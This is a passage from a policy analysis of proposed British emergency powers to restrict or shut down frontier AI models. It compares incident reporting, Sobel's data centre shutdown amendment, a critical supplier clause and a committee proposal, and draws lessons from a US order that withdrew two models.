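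### A design with a 24-hour deadline

A proposal for a more detailed reporting system appeared five months before CLTR's 2025 report. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, summarises it in *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025). Companies would have 24 hours to report an incident. The full proposal, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), borrows from American rules for industries such as aviation and nuclear power and has three phases. Before deploying a frontier model, a company would prepare a "national security case" and work out which events would count as incidents. It would then have to notify a government agency when one occurred. Afterwards, the agency would help the company change its security and safety procedures.

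A 24-hour deadline would be far too long in the hospital scenario, where officials expect more attacks the same day. It would not have helped in the Hugging Face case either, if the 24 hours began only when OpenAI discovered what had happened.

The work before deployment is more promising. A company that had already agreed what counted as an incident would find it harder to dispute the definition during an attack. If officials could read the national security case, they would also learn something about the model before anyone misused it. Such work would burden companies more than CLTR's reporting duty, but it would not amount to licensing unless they also needed the government's approval to deploy.

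The proposal's last phase deals with the cause of an incident, whereas CLTR's directions are meant to stop the immediate harm. A country could sensibly have both. California, New York and the EU already require AI incident reports, according to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. A similar British duty therefore need not add much paperwork for the leading developers. But The Future Society adds that "reporting is not response". Even if the developer in the hospital scenario reported the attack within minutes, ministers would still need some way to make it cut off the attackers.

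## Other proposed shutdown powers, and whether an order would work

Parliamentarians and ministers proposed several new powers over AI in 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres and AI systems. The government wanted to examine the companies that supply AI to essential services. Liam Byrne's Commons committee said the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model was one of the gaps it wanted filled.

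Sobel and the government both tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was close to becoming law by December. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Sobel's "last-resort" powers

Eleven other MPs sponsored Sobel's amendment, including two Conservatives, and the campaign group ControlAI backed it. The amendment, titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk means a reasonable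 likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is narrower than the one in the Civil Contingencies Act, because the compromise must already exist. In the hospital scenario, AISI's test result a week before the attack would not be enough. The attack itself probably would be enough, but the model runs in American data centres and the amendment is aimed at British ones. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the amendment would help when attackers were using UK data centres, or when someone was developing superintelligence "on UK soil", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

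Emergency regulations could already close a British data centre, so the amendment would mainly add preparation. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, set up a secure line to the secretary of state and rehearse regularly. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and fix the cause before reopening. The drills would show early on whether an order would work in practice, which was Shaffer Shane's worry.

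The drafting is weaker. Regulations "may" confer the powers, so the powers would exist only if ministers chose to make those regulations after the bill passed. The text makes it an offence to neglect the preparations, but does not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order.

The right to go to the High Court has a similar flaw. It applies when ministers respond to a breach of the preparation rules, for example by closing premises, and the court can then cancel the measures or award compensation. The text doesn't expressly extend this right to the original order, though a company could presumably still seek judicial review. The amendment requires written notice of "action taken", which could arrive after a shutdown, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible.

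Ministers did not endorse the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords in September, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government rejected the idea again. By then Sobel had introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government told them it was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

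### The government's clause of October 2026

According to Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026), Narayan warned in October that a major cyberattack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". He also told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could help it identify near misses and learn from AI incidents.

Ministers tabled their own amendment on 19 October. Its stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consulting industry, ministers would set the details in secondary legislation, which they write under powers in an Act.

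Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes more ambitious powers. Under the bill, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or a data centre could count as a "critical supplier", wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalise it for refusing.

The foreign reach predated October. Narayan had told MPs in February that the bill covered overseas suppliers that provide essential services in the UK, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records. But applying it to AI developers would be a big change for a government that had refused to regulate models directly.

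According to Smith, the clause is a power to inspect and test. Neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes a power to restrict or halt a model. The clause might give ministers the information CLTR wants them to have, but not the means to act on it.

Part 4 of the bill might supply those means. It lets the secretary of state give directions in the interests of national security, according to the amendments in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Ministers could probably use it to tell an energy company to stop using a dangerous model. If a developer counted as a critical supplier, ministers might argue that they could direct it too. That reading would bring the bill much closer to CLTR's proposal, but the developer would have good reason to contest it, because Parliament has not clearly said that Part 4 is for switching off AI models.

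The hospital scenario raises a further difficulty, because the developer's customers are the attackers, and supplying them does not make it a critical supplier to the hospital. The developer would qualify only if it also supplied some other essential service, which is likely for a leading American company but less so for a small one.

### The committee's power to stop

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes the power closest to CLTR's. That power, "to restrict or halt deployment", could include stopping a model that has not yet harmed anyone. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also lists the lack of agreed risk thresholds as a separate gap. A power to stop a model would need some threshold to trigger it.

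The committee's proposals go well beyond emergencies. The other gaps it identifies include safety evidence before release, independent checks on companies' claims and controls on their internal use of models. It also suggests that developers may need a legal duty to prevent harm. CLTR's proposed powers would fit within such a system, but Parliament could pass them without the rest.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Trigger | What they could do |
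|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | Ministers | A crisis or acute incident | Obtain information, direct companies and restrict access to models |
| Sobel | Secretary of state | An AI-related compromise posing a catastrophic risk | Shut down a data centre or an AI system running in it |
| Government clause | Government | No emergency needed, if the developer is a critical supplier | Inspect, test and require testing |
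| Commons committee | Government, accountable to Parliament | Risk thresholds, not yet defined | Restrict or halt deployment |

### How the United States withdrew Fable

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is roughly what CLTR wants British ministers to be able to do. Anthropic had released the models on a Tuesday, and the order came by that Saturday, after officials reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

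The order behind the block Ritchie complained about was an export control directive covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). The company called the order disproportionate but obeyed it, and disabled both models worldwide, including for Americans, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

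A government can therefore get a frontier model withdrawn within days, even when the developer objects. But Anthropic is an American company, and the United States can punish it in ways Britain cannot. A British minister giving the same order would have depended much more on Anthropic's willingness to comply.

The order also had a wider effect than its wording required, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. A British order to disable one function might likewise lead a company to withdraw the whole model, if that were easier or legally safer.

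In the hospital scenario, the fastest way to cut off the attackers might be to ask the US government for help. It would probably help an ally whose hospitals were under attack, but it might be less willing if the evidence were disputed and the order would cost an American company a lot of money. Britain therefore has reason to agree a procedure with the United States in advance, whatever powers Parliament grants.

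### What a British order could reach

Britain has more data centre capacity to switch off than the Fable case might suggest. Sobel told MPs in June that Greater London was Europe's largest data centre market. The bill would make Ofcom the regulator for medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and for very large ones that serve only their owners.

The cloud market is also concentrated. In the same debate, Dame Chi Onwurah, who then chaired the Commons technology committee, cited the competition regulator in saying that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Both are American, but ministers could enforce an order against their British data centres. They could also make internet providers block a service for British users, although some users would get round the block.

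Ministers could not stop a company from training a model abroad, or switch off a foreign server themselves.

How much blocking a model in Britain would help depends on where the harm comes from. Ritchie gives the example of a model that users can easily persuade into sexual conversations with children. Blocking it in Britain would protect most British children, whatever other countries decided. But it would not keep out a virus that somebody had designed abroad with a model's help. The Cabinet Office's objection that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent misuse elsewhere therefore applies to the virus, but mostly not to the chatbot. It also applies to an attack on hospitals, unless the attackers are using British servers.

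Open-weight models are even harder to shut down. Chinese developers are releasing more of them, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that they are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. The powers CLTR proposes would be of little use against copies people had already downloaded.

Sobel's approach works better in this case. Running a copy of one of the most capable models takes more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it. If ministers could order British data centres to stop running a model, they would cut off many of its British users. Determined attackers could rent servers in another country, so the order would at best delay them. For this reason, the committee treats safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate problem, but a British rule about release would not bind a Chinese company with no business in Britain.

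### Would companies keep their models out of Britain?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that taking a legal step could mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. He opposed legally requiring independent testing before models are released, and said no country could pass such a law on its own.

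There is some evidence that regulation has this drawback. Smith cites research by GovAI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no law on frontier models, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU's AI Act might explain part of the extra four percentage points, but the EU has other rules that companies dislike. Regulating models therefore seems to have a fairly small effect.

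They do not show how much the missing models mattered. Even a month without the best model for finding software flaws could be expensive. Smith points out that somebody had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70% of websites.

Reynolds's argument is much stronger against compulsory testing, which would add work to every release, than against emergency powers that ministers might never use. A vague trigger for those powers might still keep companies away, which is another reason to define the trigger precisely and allow a quick appeal.

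Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It can, but companies will accept those terms only if British customers are worth the trouble. Ritchie argues that a regulator would increase Britain's bargaining power because the government would have something to trade. That is plausible for modest rules that other countries might copy, but less so for a demand that only Britain makes.

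### Would AISI lose its early access?

Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. In October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks talking to the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said the talks had succeeded, and AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the talks were needed even with no regulator or emergency powers in place, so avoiding legislation would not guarantee access.

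Ritchie would keep AISI separate from any regulator, and points out that companies already trust it not to pass confidential information to the competition regulator or Ofcom. Separation works less well for emergency powers, because AISI is part of the government and the minister giving the order would need to know what its testers had found.

To act a week before the hospital attack, ministers would need a trigger that included AISI's test results. But the earlier ministers could act on those results, the more reason companies would have to keep their models away from AISI, because testing could give ministers evidence for restricting the models.

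A legal right to test models would remove that choice, and the committee lists the lack of one as another gap. But a company could still hand over the model and do nothing more to help. In that case, AISI would probably learn less than it does now from engineers who want its advice.

### What else would stop working?

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" because Britain depends so heavily on foreign technology. Civo sells a British alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But the Fable block showed that British users can lose a model overnight because of a decision in Washington.

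A British shutdown could do the same damage. Many customers may share a data centre, and closing it to stop one model could disable services unrelated to AI. Sobel's amendment would let ministers switch off the AI system alone, but it does not require them to try that first.

The government might not know what a shutdown order would break. Onwurah told MPs she had spent seven years asking how much the government depended on Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody tracked this across departments. A proposal to make the government publish a strategy on its reliance on foreign technology lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Vaz's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

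Ministers can reduce the damage from a shutdown by first shutting off individual accounts or functions. The powers CLTR proposes to direct companies and restrict access allow for this, so they suit most incidents better than closing a building. Regular drills would also show which hospitals could not manage without the model.

### Could ministers abuse the power?

A minister might use an emergency power to shut down an inconvenient service or punish a company. Sobel's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover much ordinary software, including anything that infers recommendations from its inputs. His amendment guards against such misuse mainly by requiring a catastrophic risk, and a court could check whether the minister had reasonable grounds to believe one existed.

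The Fable order shows how difficult that check might be. A company can hardly prove the government's concern wrong without knowing the details. A British court would need a way to examine secret evidence within days, because a company that wins six months later may already have lost its customers.

Sobel's amendment would give Parliament little control. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but they would not need to win a vote, and the order would have no expiry date. The powers CLTR proposes could easily include both a vote and a time limit, as the Civil Contingencies Act does.

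Smith similarly complains that ministers introduced the government's clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which she expected to leave a single day for proper scrutiny. Parliament will not be able to make up for this when the regulations come later, because it can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it.
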